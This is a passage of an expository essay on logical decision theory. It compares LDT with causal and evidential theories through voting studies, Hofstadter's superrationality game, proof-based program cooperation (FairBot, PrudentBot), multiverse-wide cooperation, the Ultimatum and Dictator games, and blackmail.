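Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what sort of voter determines an election's margin of victory. Under one theory, a student could imagine that her vote would induce like-minded people to vote. Under the other, her vote would indicate nothing about the result. The causal effect of her vote was the same in both cases, but more students said they would vote under the first theory.

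This is evidence that people don't reason purely as CDT recommends. It doesn't show whether they reason as LDT or EDT recommends, because both theories count the votes of like-minded people. In the psychologists' other experiment, which is more helpful here, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told that they tolerate it less well. In each group, tolerance changed in the direction that suggested a long life.

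An LDT agent would have no reason to do this, because her life expectancy doesn't depend on how she decides to respond to cold water, just as a past infection doesn't depend on whether she pets a cat. The students behaved more like people who choose an action because it would be good news, and students in the voting experiment may have been doing the same. The paper's subtitle calls the effect in elections "the voter's illusion". A defender of LDT could answer that it isn't an illusion when the voters really share their reasoning, but the students' answers don't show that they had this distinction in mind.

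Later field experiments raise doubt about whether any of the four calculations in the table describes real voters. In each calculation, the chance of swinging the result matters, so someone who comes to believe that a race is close should be more likely to vote. In two large experiments in the United States, researchers changed voters' beliefs about how close an election was. The first included over 16,000 voters in 13 states during the 2010 elections for governor. Neither experiment found evidence that believing the race was close raised turnout. People may vote out of duty or habit instead. That would not make the calculations wrong as advice, but it would affect whom an LDT voter can count as reasoning like her.

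### Hofstadter's letter

The idea that people who reason alike should count on one another is older than LDT. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reprints his June 1983 *Scientific American* column about a game he ran among twenty friends. Each friend chose once between C (cooperate) and D (defect), and that choice counted in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. If both players in a pair cooperated, each earned $3, and if both defected, each earned $1. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing.

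If everyone cooperated, each player would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. The letter told the players to get as much money for themselves as possible and not to imagine sharing it afterwards, and it forbade them to consult anyone.

Hofstadter hoped the players would all cooperate out of self-interest. If reasoning alone determines the answer, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Then either everyone cooperates and gets $57 or everyone defects and gets $19, so cooperating is better. He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on.

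He denied that this involves influence at a distance. Suppose the other players' answers to the division problem are already in sealed envelopes, and you notice that you have written 49 by mistake. Correcting your answer to 39 changes what you expect to find in the envelopes, but not what is in them.

To his disappointment, fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Arbital's introduction for economists swaps the numbers, reporting fourteen cooperators and six defectors. This must be a slip, because the introduction also describes the result as what one would expect from the first seven replies, five of which were defections. The payments in Hofstadter's column confirm this, since fourteen cooperators would have earned $39 each.

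The reasons Hofstadter's friends gave are as discouraging for him as the totals. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem but defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, which is how a causal theorist reasons. Of the cooperators, Chris Morgan flipped a coin, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. None of the three gave the superrational argument. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed the players' rationality more in the letter.

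An LDT player who expected such varied reasoning might well have defected too. Let *k* be the number of other players whose choices go with hers, and let *c* be the number of cooperators among the remaining 19 − *k*. Cooperating earns her 3(*k* + *c*) dollars and defecting earns 19 + 4*c*, so she should cooperate only when

3*k* > 19 + *c*

She needs at least seven others to move with her even if all the remaining players defect, and ten if they all cooperate. Arbital also says that moving together with two or even four others would not be enough.

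People who reason alike also don't always act alike. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia Dilemma, an oil trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. If all twenty reply or none does, nobody wins. Superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it lands on one particular number, which gives each of them just under a 2% chance of winning.

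An election can have a similar structure. If the voter's side needs 10,000 more votes and all 50,000 members of her group vote, they spend $800,000 more than necessary. An impartial LDT voter who knew roughly how many votes her side needed might therefore do better with a policy of voting with some probability less than 1.

### Are voters alike enough?

One voter's decision can be related to another's even when their reasons differ, because much the same pressures act on voters across the country and their choices show the same general trends. Hofstadter considers the objection that each person is unique, and points out that television networks forecast national results from a few towns that count early.

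However, people can be predictable as a group without any link between their individual choices. Suppose each of a million citizens tosses a weighted coin and votes if it lands heads, which happens 60% of the time. The early returns would predict turnout very accurately, but no citizen's toss would have any bearing on another's. LDT requires the voters' decisions to come from shared reasoning, and a successful forecast doesn't show that they do.

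One of the players, Scott Buresh, used himself as a guide to what the others would do without taking their choices to depend on his. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, took himself to be typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. Hofstadter complains that Buresh should have expected other calculating people to defect for the same reason, but Buresh's forecast was right.

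Real voters probably differ more than these twenty friends. One person votes from habit, another because she is angry about a tax, and a third because a neighbor offered her a ride. If someone votes because of the argument for LDT, her decision is most clearly linked to those of the few other people who accept that argument. The habitual voter will turn out whatever the LDT voter decides. Arbital says that people can at best assign probabilities to how others reason, and that nobody has formally worked out what LDT recommends in a Prisoner's Dilemma under that uncertainty. It still calls voting one of the most plausible real applications of the theory, because in a large enough population the average person may belong to a large group of linked voters even if two voters picked at random have no link.

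A group of voters also doesn't need unanimity, unlike the players in some games. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised a dilemma in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Wolf said he would press even if the other players were all logicians. If the others act independently, holding back pays more on average only if each of them has more than about an 88.6% chance of doing the same. A slight doubt about the others can therefore justify pressing, and a player who notices her own doubt has reason to suspect that they share it. In an election, if a tenth of a group's members stay at home, the group loses only about a tenth of its influence.

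How much the variety of voters matters depends on what the voter cares about. In the city of a million people, suppose each vote adds one in a million to the chance of winning. For a selfish LDT voter, voting is worthwhile only if there are more than 200,000 people, a fifth of the city, whose decisions are linked to hers, which is hard to believe. With an altruism weight of 0.01, she needs a group of only 25, including herself. An impartial voter doesn't need anyone else, because her own vote is worth $100 and costs $20.

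People who prefer the other candidate may also reason as she does about whether to vote, and if she and one of them both vote, their votes cancel out. Suppose 50,000 of her candidate's supporters and 40,000 of the other candidate's supporters share her reasoning. If that reasoning leads them to vote, her side gains a net 10,000 votes. For an impartial voter this is worth $1,000,000, but the 90,000 votes cost $1,800,000. Under LDT she should stay at home, while under CDT she should vote, since she takes everyone else's choice as fixed.

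## Is the cooperation it recommends a form of kindness?

LDT agents cooperate with their copies, pay drivers who have already rescued them, and sometimes vote when a selfish causal theorist would stay at home. This behavior need not come from kindness, because LDT concerns how an agent gets what she wants, not what she wants. Readers who conclude that the theory makes agents kind, at least towards others who follow it, confuse the two, as do those who believe it recommends selfishness.

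Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, argued against this reading in 2022 with a parable based on Newcomb's problem. A character called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, and offers an LDT agent either or both. Omicron mentions having already chosen whether to fill the first box, but has not predicted what the agent will do. The agent takes both boxes, which astonishes a CDT agent who thought LDT agents took only one. They take one in Newcomb's problem because its contents depend on a prediction of their choice. Omicron made no such prediction, so the agent would lose $1,000 by leaving the second box.

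Soares thinks this cooperation is not a form of kindness. A paperclip maximizer that follows LDT cooperates with another LDT agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because it ends up with more paperclips that way, not because it is fond of agents who reason as it does.

If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, an LDT agent defects. The rock "cooperates" whatever she does, so in the dollar version of the dilemma, defecting earns her $3 instead of $2.

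Soares allows for an exception. Suppose 10% of the opponents an agent might meet are rocks, which always cooperate, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with both them and rocks. If the agent cooperates with everyone, she always gets $2. If she defects against rocks, she gets $3 from each rock but only $1 from everyone else, an average of $1.20, so she should cooperate with the rocks too. If a share *s* of her opponents are rocks, defecting against them earns an average of 3*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 2*s*, which is less than $2 as long as rocks make up less than half of her opponents. Soares doubts that many real opponents are like this. Even if they are, the agent is nice to rocks only because of how other opponents would respond.

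### Programs that read each other's code

We can see exactly what makes an agent cooperate when the agent is a computer program. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a one-shot dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. They wanted programs that cooperate with many different opponents but are unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

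Researchers had known since the 1980s that a program could cooperate safely with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. If both players submit such a program, neither could do better by submitting a different one, a situation the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. But their cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one program's code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the two programs are no longer identical, so they defect.

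A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot avoids this problem by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must rely only on Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe how programs behave. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

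When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed using Löb's theorem, although it seems equally consistent for both to defect. Under this theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The argument then runs as follows:

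1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by steps 1 and 2 both are true.
4. Peano arithmetic can establish step 3 from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

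In outline, the proof of Löb's theorem starts by assuming that if a statement S is provable, it is true. Logicians can construct a statement L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and by combining the two it can prove S. By our assumption, S is then true. This shows that if L is provable, S is true, which is what L states. So L is provable, and S follows.

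The matching argument for mutual defection fails because FairBot searches only for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. They also don't need unlimited time, since a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

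*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that reasons a little more like an LDT agent. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies that its opponent cooperates, and two such programs cooperate with each other.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, which might seem kind. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, since FairBot gets $2 when it could have had $3 by defecting. They designed PrudentBot to correct it.

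PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition rules out opponents that would cooperate with anyone.

| Opponent | Cooperates with PrudentBot? | Defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's choice | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defect | $3 |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defect | $1 |
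| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | $2 |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | $2 |

FairBot passes the extra test because it can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot and FairBot are then in the same position as two FairBots, so they cooperate by Löb's theorem. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and uses it only for the extra test. Without this axiom, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself.

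Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program of this type needs such a test. If its choice depends only on how its opponent acts toward it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

They defend exploiting CooperateBot with an example about a cold. You have one and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you much sicker, which would give it a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the virus is a CooperateBot. Yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect people in return for the virus not mutating.

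The example works because we don't care about viruses. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if you cared about viruses nearly as much as about your friends, the payoffs would change and you would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the dollar version, for a player with altruism weight *w*, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better in both cases when *w* is above 0.5. An LDT agent with a weight of 0.6 would therefore cooperate with CooperateBot, and one with a weight of 0.4 would exploit it, even though she cares about it somewhat.

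PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues also devised TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets $1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets $2. The researchers answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Real agents can't reliably exchange source code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. The researchers also see no direct implications for people, whose ability to read each other is only slightly like reading code.

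### The Golden Rule and Kant

The advice to vote as if deciding for everyone who thinks like you may sound like a moral rule, such as the Golden Rule (treat others as you would want them to treat you) or Kant's categorical imperative (act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow). In Arbital's dialogue, the journalist asks whether LDT is something like Kant's principle, and the defender answers with the example of Parfit's hitchhiker.

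In an election, many people go through the same reasoning. In the hitchhiker case, the traveller goes through it twice, in the desert when she considers whether she will pay, and in town when she decides. The driver reasons differently, because he is only trying to earn $1,000. She pays because her decision in town is also what he read in her face, not because she is treating him as she wants him to treat her or following a principle she hopes he will adopt.

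If the traveller had no money, the Golden Rule would presumably still require the driver to take her, since he would want a lift if he were in her place. A selfish driver who followed LDT would leave her there.

Or suppose the driver can't read faces and simply believes her. Kant gave the example of a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. He argued that nobody could will this as a universal practice, because people would stop believing such promises. Kant would expect the traveller to pay, but a selfish LDT traveller has no reason to pay a driver who would have believed her anyway.

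The writer Martin Gardner distinguished morality from self-interest when he played Hofstadter's game. He said he would defect if he wanted to maximize his money and cooperate "by the Kantian imperative" if he wanted to maximize his satisfactions, and he chose to defect.

### Committing before you know what you want

A more promising argument for kindness came from an online discussion of a puzzle posed by Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory. In the puzzle, many LDT agents and a few CDT agents meet in random pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody can tell which agents are which. The LDT agents cooperate, because their opponents probably reason as they do, and the CDT agents defect. If 90% of the agents use LDT, the LDT agents average 0.9 × $2 = $1.80, while the CDT agents average 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80.

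One commenter suggested that the LDT agents do worse because they care about the larger group. He admitted he found it hard to state the difference between agents who cooperate because they care about each other and those who cooperate because they are clever enough to see that it benefits them.

Dai thought this cooperation was clearly different from kindness, because LDT agents would exploit each other if they could do so without losing anything themselves. Suppose one agent alone can decide whether to attack another and take it over. It might hold back because its decision is linked to the decisions of agents who could attack *it* elsewhere. But Dai pointed out that this reasoning is very different from caring about the other agent.

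In reply, the commenter argued that something like caring should follow from the right decision theory. In the commenter's example, an agent has just woken up, knows nothing about the world yet, and has its utility function in a sealed envelope. It can open the envelope now, or it can first commit to cooperating with every other agent that wakes up in this position and sees the same choice. If they all commit, their total utility will probably be higher, and so will the utility each agent can expect before it knows its values. The agent should therefore commit before opening the envelope.

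The commitment would protect agents from each other even when an attacker had nothing to fear. The commenter's example is an agent that could kill another in its sleep and steal five dollars. Suppose the victim values its life at $1,000,000. Before opening the envelope, an agent is equally likely to be the killer or the victim, so a policy of killing is worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1,000,000, or about −$500,000. This resembles the "veil of ignorance" in philosophy, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it.

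However, LDT doesn't put the agent in this position. An updateless agent sets aside its observations but keeps its utility function, whereas the agent with the envelope has to choose before it has one. That agent therefore needs a way to compare gains under very different values, such as extra paperclips for one agent and a longer life for another, and the LDT formula doesn't provide a way to do this. A paperclip maximizer that has always wanted paperclips could also ask why it should keep a commitment it would have made only if it hadn't known what it wanted.

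Dai's distinction still applies even if we accept the commitment. The agent spares the sleeper because both belong to a group whose members do better by committing. If the sleeper were a CDT agent that would never have made the commitment, the agent would no longer have this reason to spare it, but someone who cared about the sleeper still would.

### Helping distant strangers

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) makes the most ambitious case for broad cooperation. It combines Hofstadter's superrationality with the claim that we live in a universe or multiverse so large that it contains many civilizations we can never contact.

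Oesterheld begins with a game for twenty people who think alike. Each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to her own. If all of them give, each gets $38, and if none does, each gets $5. Suppose *k* of the other players will choose whatever a player chooses. Giving then brings her 2*k* dollars and keeping brings her $5, so she will give if *k* is at least three, even if she cares only about her own money.

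He then replaces money with values. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can do one more unit of good by her own values or 100 units by the values of others, for example by helping create a happy society full of art and science. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world full of art but also of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each should promote the other's values, even though they will never meet.

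In the simplest version, the choices of *n* agents match perfectly. Each can produce *b* units of value for herself, or *h* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. If everyone helps, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from each of the *n* helpers, so she can expect

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh*

If nobody helps, she gets *b*, so she should help whenever *kh* is greater than *b*. This rule gives her own values no special priority, and Oesterheld describes it as "the greatest good for the greatest number".

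The agents she helps don't need to be able to do anything for her, because others whom she can't help may be able to benefit her values. The links between agents can also be weak. If her cooperation raises each of a billion agents' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

This is much closer to impartial kindness than anything PrudentBot does, but Oesterheld denies that it is real altruism. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of two philosophers, one who recommends selfishness because markets then work better for everyone, and another who recommends altruism because nice people do well in life. Only the first appeals to other people's good. Oesterheld also compares superrational cooperators to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. In practice she has adopted a new goal, but only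 because it serves her selfish one.

Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book was a precursor of LDT, argued that this kind of cooperation could be a basis for morality. Oesterheld objects that it leaves out too many of those we care about, because it gives an agent reason to help only other superrational agents. That excludes young children, animals and anyone who would defect against a copy of themselves. Many philosophers are in the last group, since they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld still cares about their welfare.

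### How far the cooperation extends

Several objections concern whether distant agents would cooperate at all. One is that some may tend to do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperation makes theirs less likely. Oesterheld doubts that such agents are common, and adds that negative correlation within a group is sharply limited. If Ann always does the opposite of Bea, and Bea always does the opposite of Cal, then Ann and Cal always do the same thing. Positive correlation has no such limit, since all three could always make the same choice.

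A more serious problem for LDT is that the argument requires agents to share reasoning, whereas EDT requires only evidence about another agent's choice. Nobody has worked out how far shared reasoning extends to minds that only roughly resemble ours. Distant agents also face different options from ours, so it may be unclear what counts as cooperating, and they would have to bargain over how to share the gains.

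Oesterheld himself thinks the argument has little application between people on Earth. There are relatively few of us, and we usually deal with each other repeatedly, so ordinary causal reasons to cooperate matter more. A strategy such as tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, often keeps people cooperating without superrationality.

Oesterheld cites experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 97% of participants defected when they learned that the other player had defected, 84% defected when they learned that the other had cooperated, and only 63% defected when they didn't know. Kindness or gratitude should have made people more likely to cooperate with someone who had already cooperated, but cooperation fell from 37% to 16% when they learned this. This fits the idea that people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's,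 since it stops being useful evidence once they know what the other has done. But the usual explanation is that the participants were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, now calls the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The idea is not currently one of CLR's research priorities, according to its *Overview*, which lists work on the subject up to 2025.

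The argument also requires agents to care about what happens in places they can't reach. Someone who wants less suffering everywhere gains when a distant stranger relieves some of it. But the selfish traveller in the desert cares only about how her own life goes, and a civilization beyond her reach can't improve it, so she has no reason to help its members in return.

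## Is it selfish to refuse low offers and threats?

Following LDT often makes an agent easier to deal with, but it can also make the agent harder to bargain with. An LDT agent may turn down free money because the offer is too low, or risk ruin rather than pay a blackmailer. People have unselfish reasons to refuse as well as selfish ones, even though refusing can look like greed or pride. Sometimes, though, a selfish agent should refuse where a kinder one should pay.

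### The Ultimatum Game

Werner Güth and colleagues introduced the Ultimatum Game in 1982, and economists have used it to study refusals since. An experimenter puts up $10, and one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide it. If the other player, the responder, rejects the split, neither gets anything. The two play once, anonymously.

In the textbook analysis, the responder accepts any positive offer because a dollar is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this, offers $1 and keeps $9. Arbital traces this analysis to CDT, under which the responder takes the offer as given.

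An LDT responder compares policies. If the proposer can predict her, accepting any offer brings her $1, and rejecting everything below $5 brings her $5. Game theorists already knew that the second policy can be stable. If she holds out for $5, he can't do better than offer it, and if he offers $5, she can't do better than accept it. Game theorists usually set this solution aside because a selfish responder who was offered $1 would have no reason to refuse it. An LDT responder has a reason, because proposers who expect her to refuse $1 seldom offer it.

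Still, rejecting every offer below $5 is a blunt policy. If the proposer thinks $4.99 is fair and the responder thinks $5 is, they lose the whole $10 over a cent. Yudkowsky suggested a softer rule in unpublished discussion, which Arbital reports. The responder always accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

where the ^ sign means "to the power". The proposer keeps 10 − *q* dollars whenever she accepts, so he can expect (10 − *q*) × *p*. With an exponent of exactly 1, he could expect $5 from every low offer and would have no reason to prefer a fair one. The exponent of 1.01 makes each lower offer worth slightly less to him:

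| Offer | Chance that she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Arbital gives $4.98 and $4.97 for offers of $4 and $3, because it works from rounded percentages.

The responder doesn't have to punish low offers harshly to ensure that a proposer who cares only about money gains nothing by underpaying. If a proposer offers $4 because he honestly believes that's fair, she still accepts about five times in six.

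This rule is only a proposal. According to Arbital, nobody has proved from scratch what two LDT players should do in this game, and the $5 figure comes from outside the theory. One possible source is the Shapley value, a formula that pays each player the average amount she adds to the group. Here it gives each player $5, because the two can get $10 together and nothing alone. Arbital concedes that it may be impossible to derive a standard of fairness from nothing. The rule also wastes money, because the chance of rejection costs the two players an average of $1.68 on each $4 offer.

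If only the responder uses the rule, it doesn't stop her from claiming too much. Suppose she says her fair share is $6, and replaces the 5 in the formula with the $4 this leaves for the proposer. He can then expect $4.00 from offering $6 and $3.99 from offering $5, so he will offer $6 if he only wants money. To remove her incentive to overclaim, he needs a similar rule. He could offer $6 slightly less than five times in six and nothing otherwise, which would leave her with just under $5 on average.

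Arbital applies the same reasoning to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so any price in between benefits both. If an equal division of the $3,000 gain is fair, the price should be $6,500. An offer of $5,300 would gain the buyer $2,700 if the seller accepted, but under the rule she accepts only about 55% of the time. His expected gain is therefore about $1,490, slightly less than the $1,500 he would gain at the fair price.

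### Taking $9 from a causal theorist

A proposer who follows CDT gives in to high demands. Suppose he is certain that he faces an LDT responder, and she knows this. She can then reject every offer below $9. He predicts that she will, and because $1 is better than nothing, he offers her $9, which reverses the textbook split.

Her advantage depends on how certain he is that she would refuse a low offer. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is a CDT responder who would accept $1, he can expect $4.50 from offering $1. He would then offer as much as $5 to be sure of a deal, because that leaves him $5, but he would not offer $6, which leaves him $4.

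Something similar can happen in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when neither player knows which round will be the last. In Arbital's example, an LDT player makes it predictable that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three if her opponent always cooperates, and will defect forever if he ever defects. Every three rounds, he gets $4 if he accepts these terms and $3 if he refuses. A CDT opponent therefore accepts, and she gets $7, more than the $6 each would have got if both had always cooperated. An LDT opponent could accept only about 74% of the time, which would reduce her average to $5.96, so she would gain nothing by making the demand.

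This kind of bargaining doesn't come from a love of fairness, since the responder who settles for $5 with one proposer takes $9 from another. But she needn't be selfish to bargain this way. If she values a dollar for the proposer at *w* times a dollar for herself, an equal split is worth 5 + 5*w* to her, and a split that leaves her $1 is worth 1 + 9*w*. She prefers the equal split whenever *w* is below 1. Even someone who cares about the proposer almost as much as herself should therefore be ready to refuse $1, if this leads him to offer $5. A fundraiser playing for a hospital has the same reason to refuse low offers. Only a fully impartial responder, who doesn't mind which of them gets the money, should accept whatever he offers, because refusing would destroy $10.

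By the same calculation, $9 is better than $5. If an LDT responder could get $9 but accepts half, she must care about something besides the two players' totals, such as equality.

### What people do

People come much closer to equal shares than the textbook analysis predicts. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. When more money was at stake, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected fewer offers.

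Responders reject low offers much more often than that average. In rich Western societies, according to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, they reject offers below 20% about half the time and almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. Yudkowsky's rule is similar for low offers, rejecting a $1 offer 45% of the time, but it also rejects one $4 offer in six, which few people do. A group of Kenyan farmers was stricter than the Western responders in a study described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, with almost half of them rejecting offers of 30%.

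People don't seem to refuse low offers out of inexperience. Cooper and Dutcher found in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* that as responders gain experience, they become more likely to reject low offers and to accept high ones.

One explanation is that people dislike unequal shares. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player who has *x* dollars while the other has *y* gets a utility of

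*x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

*α* measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and *β* how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is no larger than *α*. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) derives the lowest offer that such a responder accepts. With $10 to divide, it is 10*α* / (1 + 2*α*) dollars, which is $2.50 if *α* is 0.5, $3.33 if *α* is 1, and always less than $5. With either value of *α*, she refuses $1 even under CDT, because she would rather both players had nothing than see the proposer $8 ahead.

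Fehr and Schmidt change only the responder's utility function, while Yudkowsky's rule changes only the decision theory. If a machine chose the split at random, a responder who strongly dislikes inequality would still refuse $1, but a selfish LDT responder would take it because the machine's offer doesn't depend on any forecast of her answer.

There is also evidence that neither account is complete. Cooper and Dutcher's data best fit reciprocity, the idea that people reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment. In some experiments, each player starts with $10 and the two must share a $10 loss. If the responder refuses the proposed split, both lose everything. The possible final sums are the same as in the ordinary game, but Cochard and Flage found in a meta-analysis of 33 studies that responders demand more when sharing a loss. Neither a selfish LDT calculation nor Fehr and Schmidt's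 original formula predicts this difference if it uses only the final sums.

Proposers may be entirely selfish and offer 40% because they fear rejection, as Wells and Rand (2013) argue in *Strategic Self-Interest Can Explain Seemingly 'Fair' Offers in the Ultimatum Game*. In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues reported experiments in four countries in which the most common offer was the one that earned proposers the most, given how often responders rejected offers. But *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) cites later results that don't fit this explanation. In an analysis by Lin and Sunder, 60% of proposers offered more than the most profitable amount. In most of the 15 small-scale societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied, the most common offer was also well above the most profitable one. Many proposers therefore seem to be partly generous, unless they badly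 overestimate the risk of rejection.

Fear of rejection also can't explain why responders reject offers. Some researchers have tried to explain this with evolutionary models, including one by Rand and colleagues in 2013. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, however, Akdeniz and van Veelen find that the 2013 model's results come mainly from bias in the mutations, the random changes that introduce new strategies.

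Arbital suggests that real people might behave more like LDT agents than CDT agents, though it adds that they clearly follow neither theory. The experiments fit this, but a CDT agent who resents unfair treatment would behave in much the same way.

### The Dictator Game

As *Social preferences across different populations* explains, high offers in the Ultimatum Game could come from a wish to be fair or from fear of rejection. The Dictator Game removes that fear because the other player has to take whatever she receives. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the results of many such experiments. According to Cochard and Flage, he found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money. Zhang and Ortmann checked the analysis in 2014 and found it robust, with the important exception that dictators give less if they can also take money from the other player.

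The dictator game separates selfish LDT agents from generous ones if the roles are fixed. The recipient makes no choice, and the output of the dictator's decision procedure affects only the split. A selfish dictator therefore keeps the whole $10 under LDT, as she would under CDT or EDT. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator gives nothing if *β* is below 0.5 and shares equally if it is above 0.5. If Engel's dictators saw their roles as fixed, most of them were not purely selfish.

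But suppose a coin toss decides who will be the dictator, and both players reason alike. Suppose also that the utility of money is its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A selfish agent who chooses her policy before the toss can then expect:

- Keep everything if dictator: ½ × √10 + ½ × √0 = 1.58
- Share equally if dictator: ½ × √5 + ½ × √5 = 2.24

If a selfish agent can keep choosing as she would have before she knew which player she was, she adopts the second policy and gives away $5 even after the coin has made her the dictator. She follows this policy to insure herself against losing the toss, though the gift looks generous.

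The result depends on both assumptions. If every dollar were worth the same to her, she would get $5 on average from any division and would have no reason to share. The players also have to be fairly similar. If the other player adopts the same policy with probability *m* and the opposite policy otherwise, sharing is worth more only when *m* is above about 71%. Experimenters often assign the roles by lot, so an equal split could in principle come from a selfish LDT agent, although for most people generosity is a much simpler explanation.

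### A threat that harms other people

A blackmailer also makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but refusing leaves the victim worse off than if the two had never met. In one of Arbital's examples, you and an enemy share a terrible secret. The enemy sets up a program that will publish it unless you send 10 bitcoins. Publication would greatly harm both of you. Under CDT, you should pay, because once the program is set up, losing the bitcoins is less bad for you than having the secret published.

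An LDT agent also considers how her response to threats affects her chance of being threatened. Arbital describes a hypothetical organization run entirely by software, with code that anyone can inspect. If the code shows that the organization never gives in to threats, a blackmailer who reads it has nothing to gain by making one.

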